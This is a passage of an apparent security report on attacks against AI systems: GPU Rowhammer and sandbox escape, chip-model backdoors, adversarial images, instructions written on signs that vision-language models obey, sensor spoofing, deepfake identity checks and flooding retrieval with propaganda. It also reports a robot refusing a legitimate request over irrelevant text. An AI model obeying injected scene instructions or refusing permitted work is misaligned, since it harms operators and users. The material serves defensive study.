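All these Rowhammer attacks require the attacker to run a program on the victim's physical card. On a shared cloud GPU, the attacker can rent time. If the news company has the card to itself, the attacker needs another way to run code on it, such as a malicious package. A package that runs with the company's own permissions can already read its files and change its model, so Rowhammer would add little. Rowhammer matters more when the company has confined the untrusted code, for example in a sandbox for an AI agent, because the bit flips can let the code escape.

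Damaging another customer's weights directly also requires the two customers' data to be close together in memory. This can happen when a provider lets customers take turns on one card. Some server cards can be split into separate hardware partitions, but according to Yamamoto and Matsuura the A4000 and A6000 cannot. The Next Web says sharing is common in cloud AI services, but gives no figures. The takeover attacks don't need a second customer.

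Nvidia advises using error correction, but GPUBreach (Lin et al.) reports that two cloud providers leave it off by default on these cards. Error correction can slow a card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. GPUThor weakens the protection, but attacks still take far longer with error correction on.

Memory type excludes more AI systems than any other condition. The big server cards use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks chips on top of each other. The GPUThor team found no flips on an A30, which has HBM, or on an RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X. They also found none on several cards with GDDR6, including Nvidia's newer Ada generation, so memory type alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable. They tested only one gigabyte on each of these cards, with patterns developed for the four vulnerable cards.

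This is good evidence that GPUThor does not work on those cards, but weak evidence that no other attack would. GPUHammer cites laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips outside any GPU flipped bits after about 20,000 row openings, so HBM2 is not immune. The Next Web also reports that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but the GPUThor paper lists no GDDR7 card among those it tested. According to GPUBreach, Nvidia says in its own notice that several generations of its GPUs may be affected.

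Some attacks require knowledge of the weights and others don't. GPUHammer needed only to hit the top exponent bit of some weight. To plant a backdoor or make the model's replies longer, an attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate which bits matter. Attackers who have only the weights the news company started from would have to guess whether retraining had changed which bits matter. An attacker who has taken over the page tables doesn't have to guess, because they can read the current weights from memory.

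The news company meets all the conditions only if it rents a shared, vulnerable workstation card from a provider that leaves error correction off. It could avoid most of the risk by renting a whole card with HBM, at a higher price. When Sims covered GDDRHammer, nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside the laboratory.

### Chips altered before delivery

A hardware Trojan is a harmful change that someone makes to a chip deliberately, unlike the unintended weakness that Rowhammer exploits. It usually has one part that detects a rare signal and another that does the damage, such as leaking data or changing a result. Someone could add it during design, when companies buy ready-made circuit blocks from suppliers, or during manufacture. Some small AI systems run on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer sets up by loading a file. An attacker could add a Trojan to these chips by changing the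 file, without access to a factory.

A hardware Trojan is harder to remove than the other forms of tampering in this report because replacing the software or the weights leaves it in place. It is also hard to find, since a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and ordinary tests never produce the signal that activates it.

HAMLOCK, an attack published in 2025, divides a backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker alters the model slightly so that a few of its artificial neurons produce unusually high values when a trigger appears in the picture. These values don't cause a wrong answer by themselves, but a small circuit in the chip checks a few of their bits and changes the model's final scores when the values are high. A defender who tests the model on other hardware, or the chip with other models, finds nothing wrong.

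In tests on image classifiers, HAMLOCK succeeded nearly every time, barely affected ordinary accuracy, and evaded the leading backdoor detection methods. The extra circuits took as little as 0.01% more area and power, which is less than the normal variation between chips. But the attacker has to control both the chip and the model that runs on it, as a supplier that sells the two together could. An attacker who can alter only the chip would have to persuade the victim to use a particular model.

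No public investigation has shown that a commercial AI chip contains a Trojan. The best-known accusation concerns the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the chip. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for advanced chips to report their location, and American experts' claims that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

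Nvidia denied that its chips contain any backdoor for remote access or control. A few days later David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers, because anyone could find a secret way in. The Chinese agency published no technical evidence, such as a suspicious circuit or unexplained network traffic. It based its argument on what American politicians wanted and what Nvidia might be able to build.

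Nvidia's denial isn't proof either, since the company had a large market to lose and customers can't easily verify what it says. Both governments also had commercial and political reasons for their positions. The public evidence doesn't support the accusation. The worry behind it is still reasonable, because a country that buys chips from a rival has to trust a supplier it can't fully inspect.

### What running hardware gives away

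Side channels can leak private information without changing the system's answers. For example, a server can reply sooner if it has already processed and stored the same opening words from someone else's request. An attacker who sends many guesses and measures the delays may learn how another user's request began. This is one reason vLLM can restrict reuse of stored openings to one user or group, which also limits how many people a flipped bit in them can affect.

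Mixture-of-experts models leak information in another way, because which sub-networks they use depends on the text. In *Groundhog*, Lin and colleagues cite an attack called MoEcho that uses traces of this activity to infer users' prompts and the model's replies. The GPUThor paper lists other work in which attackers recovered model parameters by observing a shared GPU, or read AI output that an earlier program had left in GPU memory.

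Data can also leak as it moves between chips. In 2021 an attack called Hermes rebuilt complete models by recording the unencrypted traffic between a computer's main processor and its GPU. The attack needed a recording device on that connection, so the attacker would more likely be someone with access to the data centre than another customer. Newer server hardware can encrypt this traffic.

For the news company, leaked user questions are a bigger concern than leaked weights, because the questions are private and most of what the weights contain is already public. A reader who asks about an illness or a bank's solvency would not expect another tenant to find out. A stolen copy of a private model also helps with other attacks, because it gives the attacker the weights needed to calculate which bits to flip.

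Rowhammer attackers use side channels too. The GPUThor team could not see directly when error correction had repaired a bit. But a program that normally finished in 4.5 milliseconds took 7.6 milliseconds when a repair occurred, so they could infer from the delay that they had found a weak cell.

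## False images and sensor readings

An attacker only has to upload a picture to attack the news assistant, whereas Rowhammer requires running a program on the victim's graphics card.

A picture can be false in two ways. An adversarial example shows a real scene, altered so that the model misreads it. For example, an assistant might say a street in Lyon is in Madrid because the photograph contains changes too small to see. A fabrication shows an event that never happened, and the model can describe the picture correctly but still treat the event as real. Given a computer-generated photograph of a crowd outside a bank, an assistant might correctly describe the crowd and the sign over the door, then report that customers are withdrawing their savings.

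Adversarial examples and fabrications need different defences. Training a model to ignore tiny changes does not protect against a fabrication, because the model interprets the image correctly but the image itself is false. A reliable record of a picture's origin would expose the fabrication, but it would not help with a stop sign covered in misleading stickers, because the photograph of the sign is genuine.

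### How invisible changes add up

An image classifier commonly receives a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. Most picture files store each number in 8 bits, so the smallest possible change on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1/255, which is too small for anyone to see.

The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε does best to raise it where the weight is positive and lower it where the weight is negative. If the picture has n numbers and the average size of a weight is m, the score shifts by

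ε × m × n = 1/255 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9

A shift of 5.9 in the score can raise the classifier's confidence in an answer from 5% to 95%, using the logistic function that usually converts scores to probabilities. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.015. The attacker can move it much further because they know the sign of every weight.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and extended it to deep networks, which have many layers of weights. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate, for each number in the picture, whether raising it would increase the loss L. The fast gradient sign method then moves every number by ε in the harmful direction:

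η = ε × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; w), y*))

Here η is the change to the picture, y* is the correct answer, and ∇ₓ L is the list of slopes showing how the loss responds to each number in x. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust w and lower the loss, while the attacker adjusts x to raise it.

At an ε of 0.25, people can see the changes to a handwritten digit but can still read it easily. A simple classifier got 99.9% of these altered pictures wrong. A better network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63% to 69% for the same method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

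Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the simple classifier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. If it were right, a picture and its altered copy should lie in the same region, where the network acts as a single linear function. They lay in different regions, and the network's behaviour changed more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The worked case therefore explains how tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. The attack still works on them because it needs only the slopes.

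### From picture files to street signs

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues made a network label a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich, using changes that people could not see. They also found that the same altered picture often fooled networks with other designs and other training data, an effect known as transfer.

A faint alteration that works in an image file can fail on a real road sign, because a car's camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles and in changing light. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues instead put bold stickers on a stop sign, in a pattern they had calculated to work across many views. Wang, Xie and colleagues repeated the method on a research model in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), and it succeeded 60.5% of the time, close to the 63.5% originally reported.

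Wang and colleagues then used such stickers to try to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four car models from best-selling US brands. They designed the stickers on public AI models because carmakers keep theirs secret. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

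One likely reason is that the cars remember signs. Once a car has recognised a sign, it keeps it in memory until it has driven past. To hide a sign, the attacker therefore has to fool the car at every moment when it might recognise the sign. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of k such moments, and the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign is

pᵏ

An attacker who wants to hide a sign from a car must fool it at every moment when it could detect the sign. If the attack succeeds with probability p at each of k independent moments, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is pᵏ, which is only 12% when p is 0.9 and k is 20. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, so the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and success is almost certain with the same values. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results this way, some hiding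 attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

### Steering a car with a screen

Some newer driving systems use one model to process camera images and plan the car's path, with no separate part for reading signs. *Off the Rails*, a 2026 paper, tested printed patches against several such planners in simulation, and the effect varied widely. One planner's driving score fell by at most 3.3%. The same planner did badly when the attacker could alter the digital image directly, so the paper does not attribute the small drop to general robustness.

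In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a changeable patch, shown on a screen on the back of the attacker's car as it drives in front of the victim car. Before the trip, the attacker calculates a set of patterns that each push the victim car's planner towards a certain turn. A rear-facing camera tracks how the victim car responds, and the system switches to a stronger pattern if the car doesn't turn sharply enough. The victim car keeps obeying traffic rules, so a passenger who doesn't know the city may notice nothing.

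In a simulator, the attack brought the victim car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. It also worked on a small physical car. The attacker needs the planner's weights or a similar model, and must stay in front of the victim car for the whole journey. Nobody has shown that the method works on a commercial robotaxi, which usually has sensors besides cameras.

### Altered pictures and vision-language models

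The news assistant can answer questions about photographs because its model accepts pictures as well as text. Attackers can't get the weights of the leading commercial models of this type, so they have to develop attacks on other models and rely on those attacks transferring.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) altered pictures using ALBEF, a public model, then asked other models to caption them. The attack had a success rate of 67.7% on Claude 3.5 and 67.5% on GPT-4o. An attack counts as a success when the caption's measured similarity to the picture falls below a threshold. The rates are averaged over a range of thresholds, so they are not the share of captions that were plainly wrong. Spoiling a caption is also easier than making the model give one particular false answer.

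*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer works less well against commercial models. Its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 therefore used a stronger method, which calculates the changes on several public models at once and varies the picture as it does so. The news company is an easier target than these models because the model it started from is public.

### Training against the attack, and proving a limit

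In adversarial training, a developer generates altered pictures throughout training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and altered pictures equal weight in training. Their network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly. Training on pictures with random noise barely helped, which fits the arithmetic of the simple classifier. The trained network's average confidence when it misclassified an altered picture was still 81.4%, so rejecting uncertain answers would not reliably catch these attacks.

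The result comes from a small network and one attack of a fixed size. An attacker who takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one usually does more damage than one who uses the single-step method. Stickers can also change a few pixels by far more than the training allowed for. Adversarial training makes attacks harder but does not guarantee protection.

A certified bound does give one. For the simple classifier it follows from the arithmetic above: if a picture's score is more than 5.9 from the boundary, no change of 1/255 per number can alter the answer. Deep networks need other methods. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If the noise has strength σ and the winning answer has a share p of the votes, the answer is certain to stay the same for any change of size up to

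R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. With σ at 0.25 and 99% of the votes, R is 0.58. Changing all 150,528 numbers by 1/255 would be invisible, but the size of that change is 1.52, so the guarantee would not cover it. Stronger noise extends the guarantee but makes the picture harder for the model to classify. The guarantee also does not establish whether the scene is real.

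### Instructions written in the scene

An attacker can inject a prompt through a vision-language model's camera by writing an instruction on a sign. The attack relies on the model reading the sign correctly and obeying it. A filter that checks only text input will miss the instruction.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed signs could mislead a small robot car. They parked another robot in its path, so the correct decision was to stop, and put up a sign telling the car to go ahead. The table shows how often the model chose to proceed.

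| Model | No sign | Sign on the parked robot | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one case GPT-4o's output mentioned that the car could hit something, but the model still followed the sign. Burbano and colleagues think the attacks carried over to new scenes better on GPT-4o because it reads text better, so a more capable model can be easier to attack this way.

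The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In a simulated test with a drone looking for a safe roof to land on, GPT-4o followed badly worded signs about 6% of the time, well-worded signs in plain colours 25.5% of the time, and well-worded signs in optimised colours 72.8% of the time. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders may not understand them. The attackers could query the model beforehand and knew the instructions its operator had given it.

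In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) used less carefully designed notes. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three baskets, laid one of 20 printed notes on it, and asked a model to plan how a robot arm should sort the items. Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes disguised as orders from the system or its operator worked on all three. Spelling out the full sorting rule in the robot's instructions made the attacks more successful. The models only wrote plans, which no robot arm carried out.

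The model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. The models had noticed the text and treated it as a legitimate order. Telling them in advance to ignore text in the scene stopped 75% to 100% of the attacks, depending on the model, and a second verification step stopped 85% to 100%. Blotting out all text before the model saw the picture stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a robot from reading labels.

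Robots can also respond wrongly to written text around them. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a test in which a robot arm using GPT-4o was told to box a toy that had a handwritten note saying its paint was still wet. The arm ignored the note. In another test, it refused a legitimate request because of irrelevant words in a nearby artwork. A useful robot has to obey some signs from strangers and ignore others, much as a news assistant has to use articles without following instructions in them.

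### False signals to sensors

A sticker on a stop sign can make a model misinterpret an accurate camera image, whereas sensor spoofing makes the measurement itself false. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies adversarial attacks as digital and sensor spoofing as physical, but printed patches don't fit that division because they are physical adversarial attacks.

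Most research on spoofing concerns vehicles. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on such attacks and the defences against them. The table summarises the methods described in that review and the conditions that limit each. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing the echoes.

| Sensor | How an attacker falsifies the reading | What limits the attack |
|---|---|---|
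| Camera | Projected images, infrared or laser light, or sound that disturbs the image stabiliser | Lighting, distance and a view that changes as the vehicle moves |
| Lidar | Laser pulses that imitate or overwrite real echoes | Aim, viewing angle, weather and protections in newer units |
| Radar | Signals that imitate or jam the radar's own | Signals that weaken with distance, and the need for exact control of angle |
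| Satellite positioning | Forged satellite signals | Accuracy of only a few metres, and cross-checks against other sensors |
| Motion sensors | Sound or electromagnetic waves that create false movement | Short range, precise alignment and shielding |

Attacks on lidar can add false objects to its readings or remove real ones. Until recently, researchers had shown these attacks only in the laboratory or against vehicles at walking pace. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), describes an attack on a car travelling at 60 km/h. The roadside device could aim at the car from 110 metres away, using an infrared camera to find the lidar by its laser light and a motor to keep the attacking laser pointed at it. The attack hid an object at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly its braking distance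 at that speed.

Sato and colleagues assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. They also ran a removal test in which driving software controlled the vehicle, and the vehicle hit a mock-up of a parked car. According to their project page, this test took place at 5 km/h, at night and on a private road. The high-speed tests show that the laser can blind the sensor, and the crash shows what the software does next, but no test combined high speed with software control.

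Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't predict when to send a false echo. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar checks that the gap between two returning pulses matches the gap between the two it sent. Sato and colleagues got past this by firing pulses so fast that some pairs matched the gap by chance. A more complicated fingerprint would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

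*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes a cheaper method, which uses ordinary mirrors to hide a traffic cone from a lidar or produce a phantom obstacle. In the tests, however, the car drove at less than 8 km/h and the researchers avoided strong wind. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked the software a robot uses to locate itself and shifted its estimated position by several metres. Adding false points worked better than removing real ones in simulation, but worse outdoors, because the device could insert points in only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

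Fooling a sensor often doesn't change how a vehicle drives. Most self-driving cars combine several sensors, so a false lidar reading matters only if the software gives the lidar more weight than the camera at that moment. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a phantom car, which has to appear very close to trigger emergency braking directly. That is hard to do with modern lidar, but a phantom at medium range that seems to move for long enough could make the software predict a collision and brake. Other researchers have built objects whose shapes fool the camera and the lidar at the same time.

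### Forged faces and documents

Banks and other services often check a new customer's identity automatically. The customer photographs an identity document and then appears on video. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes a procedure in which the system accepts the customer if the face in the video matches the document and a liveness check finds a real person in front of the camera. An attacker who has a victim's document can pass the face match with face-swap software, which replaces one face with another in real time.

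A forger can hold a false document up to the camera, which is called a presentation attack, or bypass the camera and feed a false picture directly into the data stream, which is called an injection attack. A virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a real camera, is enough for an injection attack. Signs of printing, such as paper texture, can reveal a presentation attack, but an injected picture may lack them because it need not have been taken with a camera.

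*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar and Ramachandra, 2026) tested detectors on a kind of synthetic identity card the detectors had not seen. Even the best publicly available models accepted more than 25% of the forgeries at security-oriented settings. The paper also describes OnlyFake, an underground service that sold generated passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them.

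*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) found, by contrast, that open-source image models copy a document's layout and colours but not its authentic fine detail, so they are a limited threat where someone examines material and texture. The two results are compatible because many remote checks use only a compressed photograph, in which such detail may not survive. Some documents also contain a chip whose cryptographically protected data resists visual forgery, but reading it takes special equipment and many remote services don't use it.

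### How well liveness checks work

Many liveness checks ask the customer to perform a randomly chosen action, such as turning their head or covering one eye. A recording can't follow such instructions, but a live face swap copies the movements of the person behind it. The check therefore also has to look for visual errors that the movement produces in the false face.

In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested this with six volunteers and two public face-swap tools. Their system let through two of 72 attacks (2.8%) and rejected four of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few sessions, the true rates could be quite different. At these rates, a bank where one applicant in a thousand was an attacker would turn away about 114 honest customers for every attacker it caught.

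The study is more informative about which actions help. It measures the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher suspicion score than a random genuine session, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 across all the actions together. But when volunteers covered part of their face, the score against one of the tools, FaceFusion, fell from 0.910 to 0.840. FaceFusion ran with a feature that keeps hands visible in front of the swapped face. This probably explains the drop, but the researchers did not test the tool with the feature off.

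Attackers also took about a second longer to complete an action, partly because the software needed time to draw the false face. The delay could serve as an extra warning sign until faster hardware removes it. Some actions that a service chose a few years ago may no longer help, so Firc and colleagues recommend retesting them as the tools change.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

People increasingly ask chatbots whether a picture is genuine, and the news assistant would get such questions daily. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested three chatbots on videos with the visible watermarks removed. The videos came from Sora, a video generator made by OpenAI, which also makes ChatGPT. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%.

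According to The Decoder, the test used 20 videos that illustrated false claims, and the analysts asked each chatbot about each video in two ways. About 40 answers per chatbot are enough to show that the failure is common but too few to rank the three with confidence. The published rates cover only fake videos, so they don't show how often a chatbot calls a real video fake, and a chatbot that called everything fake would have had a perfect score.

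Chatbots also do badly with real pictures. In 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review published a test in which seven chatbots were asked to identify the place, date and photographer of news photographs. Only 14 of 280 answers got all three right. That standard is demanding, but a human fact-checker could find the same information fairly quickly by searching for the picture online.

According to a report by the news agency AFP, carried by NDTV, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both identified a picture of a protest as genuine, although someone had made it with Gemini. Such errors can make a fabrication aimed at the public more convincing, and the person who makes the picture needs no technical knowledge of the assistants.

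The companies dispute some of these tests. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported errors, Google replied that the charity had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims. The objection is reasonable, since a chatbot with web search can find a published debunking that was not in the model's training data. But search helps only after someone has investigated the picture, and a new fabrication does most of its damage before then.

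### Marks of origin

The developer of an image generator can mark the pictures it makes, either visibly or with a hidden pattern that software can detect. A camera or editing program can also attach a signed record of where a picture came from and how it was edited. A system can then check the mark or record instead of judging the picture by its appearance.

These marks work well when they are present. The chatbots in the NewsGuard test had trouble mainly with videos that had lost their watermark, but Chomnalez and Marchl note that removing it is easy. An attacker can also use a generator that adds no marks. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show whether an image is real, and a signed record is most useful for confirming genuine pictures. Even then, the record may confirm only which device took the picture, since a camera can sign a photograph of a screen.

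For identity checks, a signed record could be more useful, because the service can require one. If it accepted video only from approved camera hardware that signs each frame, it would block virtual cameras, but it would also turn away customers with older phones. The news company can't be that strict, because a witness's photograph has often passed through messaging apps that remove such records. Its assistant could instead describe an unsigned picture without treating it as evidence, and report a run on the bank only when another source confirms it.

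## Information noise: flooding what an AI system reads

Information noise is material that someone adds in such volume that it crowds out or outweighs the true signals a system depends on. For example, an assistant that reports a run on a bank only when a second source confirms it is hard to fool with one fabricated photograph, but an attacker can write the second source too, and many more. Because the harm comes from the volume, removing any one of five hundred misleading articles changes almost nothing.

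Unlike poisoning, a flood of articles can mislead a model that nobody has altered. It becomes poisoning only if a developer later trains a model on the articles. It also differs from evasion, because a model that repeats false reports has usually read them correctly. A wrong answer doesn't prove that anyone planned it, because much of the web is repetitive and wrong without any attacker behind it, and that content can cause the same errors.

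### Alarm flooding

Suppose the news company uses a detector, a model that watches its servers and raises an alarm when activity looks like an intrusion. On a normal day it raises 1,000 false alarms and the staff can check 1,500, so they look at everything. An attacker then generates 50,000 harmless events that resemble an intrusion, such as failed logins, and 20% of them raise an alarm:

1,000 + 0.20 × 50,000 = 11,000 alarms

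1,500 / 11,000 ≈ 14%

If the staff pick alarms at random, an intruder who sets off one alarm now has about an 86% chance of escaping notice that day, and one who sets off five has a 48% chance. The detector still classifies each event as it did the day before, but the staff don't have time to check most of the alarms. Even 10,000 decoys would halve the share of alarms they can check.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists this as spamming an AI system with chaff data, named after the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar. MITRE grades it "Feasible", below "Demonstrated" and below "Realized", which means real attackers have used the technique. The entry also covers attacks that make an AI agent produce large numbers of minor events for people to review or actions for them to approve. This weakens human approval, one of the better defences against prompt injection, because someone who has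 approved three hundred harmless requests may not read the next one carefully.

Smith and Ingram warn that flooding can also affect other systems that act on the detector's output. If the company's firewall automatically blocks every address the detector flags, an attacker could lock out customers by imitating their addresses.

The staff could check the most serious alarms first, but a careful attacker makes the decoys look serious. They could make the detector less sensitive, but that would suppress some real alarms too. Merging similar alarms works better, since thousands of nearly identical ones from the same address are combined into one. The attacker then has to vary the decoys and spread them over many addresses. If each address were limited to 100 events a day, sending 50,000 decoys in a day would take 500 addresses, a modest number for anyone who rents a network of hijacked computers.

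### Requests that use up computing time

An attacker can also overload the model itself. ATLAS calls this denial of AI service and grades it "Demonstrated". AI systems are attractive targets because they need scarce, expensive hardware. A related technique, cost harvesting, is meant to run up the victim's bill. If the company's cloud provider adds machines automatically as demand rises, the assistant may keep working while the company pays for the attacker's traffic.

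The attacker can send many ordinary requests or a few that take a lot of computation, such as those that contain a very long text, require a very long reply or involve complicated reasoning. Researchers have also built "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use as much energy and time as possible. With an agent, the attacker can plant an instruction that makes it run needless searches or loop endlessly. This is a form of prompt injection, and the harm is a large bill. A single demanding request is a borderline case of noise because it relies on the computation it requires rather than on the number of requests.

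A limit on the number of requests stops simple floods but not requests that each take a lot of computing time. If an ordinary answer takes 300 tokens and the longest possible one takes 12,000, a user allowed 100 requests a day could use 1.2 million tokens, as much as 4,000 ordinary answers. MITRE notes that a few heavy requests may be harder to detect and block than a flood. The company should therefore limit each user's computing time and cap the length of replies, which would do little harm to a news assistant.

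### How a flood reaches an answer

The other form of noise targets the documents a system reads. Suppose the assistant's search step treats all matching pages alike and returns ten of them. If T accurate pages and F false ones match the question, the expected number of false pages in the results is

10 × F / (T + F)

With 500 accurate articles and 20 false ones, the formula gives about 0.4. With two accurate articles and the same 20 false ones, it gives about 9. Researchers call the second situation a data void, a topic with few good sources. The attacker's 20 pages dominate the answer only in the data void. Real search engines rank pages by more than relevance, so the formula is only a starting point.

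### The Pravda network

The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and official statements in dozens of languages. The French agency Viginum identified it in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them; one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month.

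In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project suggested that the network's real audience was machines. It used the term "LLM grooming" for filling the web with a point of view so that language models will reproduce it. The group's announcement referred to a "likelihood" that the material was flooding training data, and its researchers wrote only of "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

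In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, published in March 2025, NewsGuard made the stronger claim that the network was deliberately infiltrating the material chatbots retrieve, and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). According to the full text, reprinted by the AI Incident Database (2025), analysts put each of 15 false claims to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a prompt that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from a user trying to produce misinformation, which sometimes included instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

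Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues challenged this in October 2025 in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In April, they tested four chatbots with 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard, three covered well-known false claims that reputable media had debunked, and five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites. They put each prompt to each chatbot eight times, four from Manchester and four from Bern.

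| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated a false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| What counted as repeating | Stating the claim as fact, or with only a warning to be cautious | Confirming the claim |
| Cited a Pravda site | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The first rate is almost seven times the second, but the citation rates are much closer, so much of the gap probably comes from the scoring and the prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to produce misinformation. Sadeghi told DW, the German broadcaster, that these were more likely to succeed, but that neutral and leading prompts also produced false claims. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts.

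Their own sample is small too, covering only 13 stories. Asking each of the 13 questions 32 times does show how stable the answers are. The averages also hide differences between products. Copilot accounted for nearly all the Pravda citations, while Gemini confirmed false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda mainly because of data voids. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 14 were replies to NewsGuard's very specific prompts and 20 to the researchers' own obscure ones. They reason that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions. They add that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately.

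The evidence for data voids is good, but it is not strong evidence against a deliberate flood. As the formula shows, a flood of search results should succeed mainly where there is little else to find. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them, and it can also create them, since an invented scandal is a data void on the day it appears. The researchers accept that someone may create voids on purpose. Their study does show that an ordinary user with an ordinary question was unlikely to see Pravda's claims.

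The study also found that only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. But about a third of the other 30 presented the network's sites as one side of "conflicting reports", which can mislead readers when that side invented the story.

Intent is harder to establish. Low readership could mean that the operation was aimed at machines, or that it was a low-budget effort that failed to find readers. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that someone in the business had the idea, but not that TigerWeb was carrying it out. Alyukov and colleagues also note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* reports more direct evidence from another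 operation. Documents leaked to Bloomberg from a Kremlin-linked disinformation unit describe 200,000 German web pages that the unit created to manipulate AI sources.

### Traces in the training data

Tests of chatbots with web search provide little evidence about training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. This is a tiny share, since one monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items. However, some attacks on training depend more on the number of documents than on their share.

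DFRLab could not test whether models had learned from these pages, because the training data of the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023. Instead, it tested older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article to see whether the model would continue the text. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

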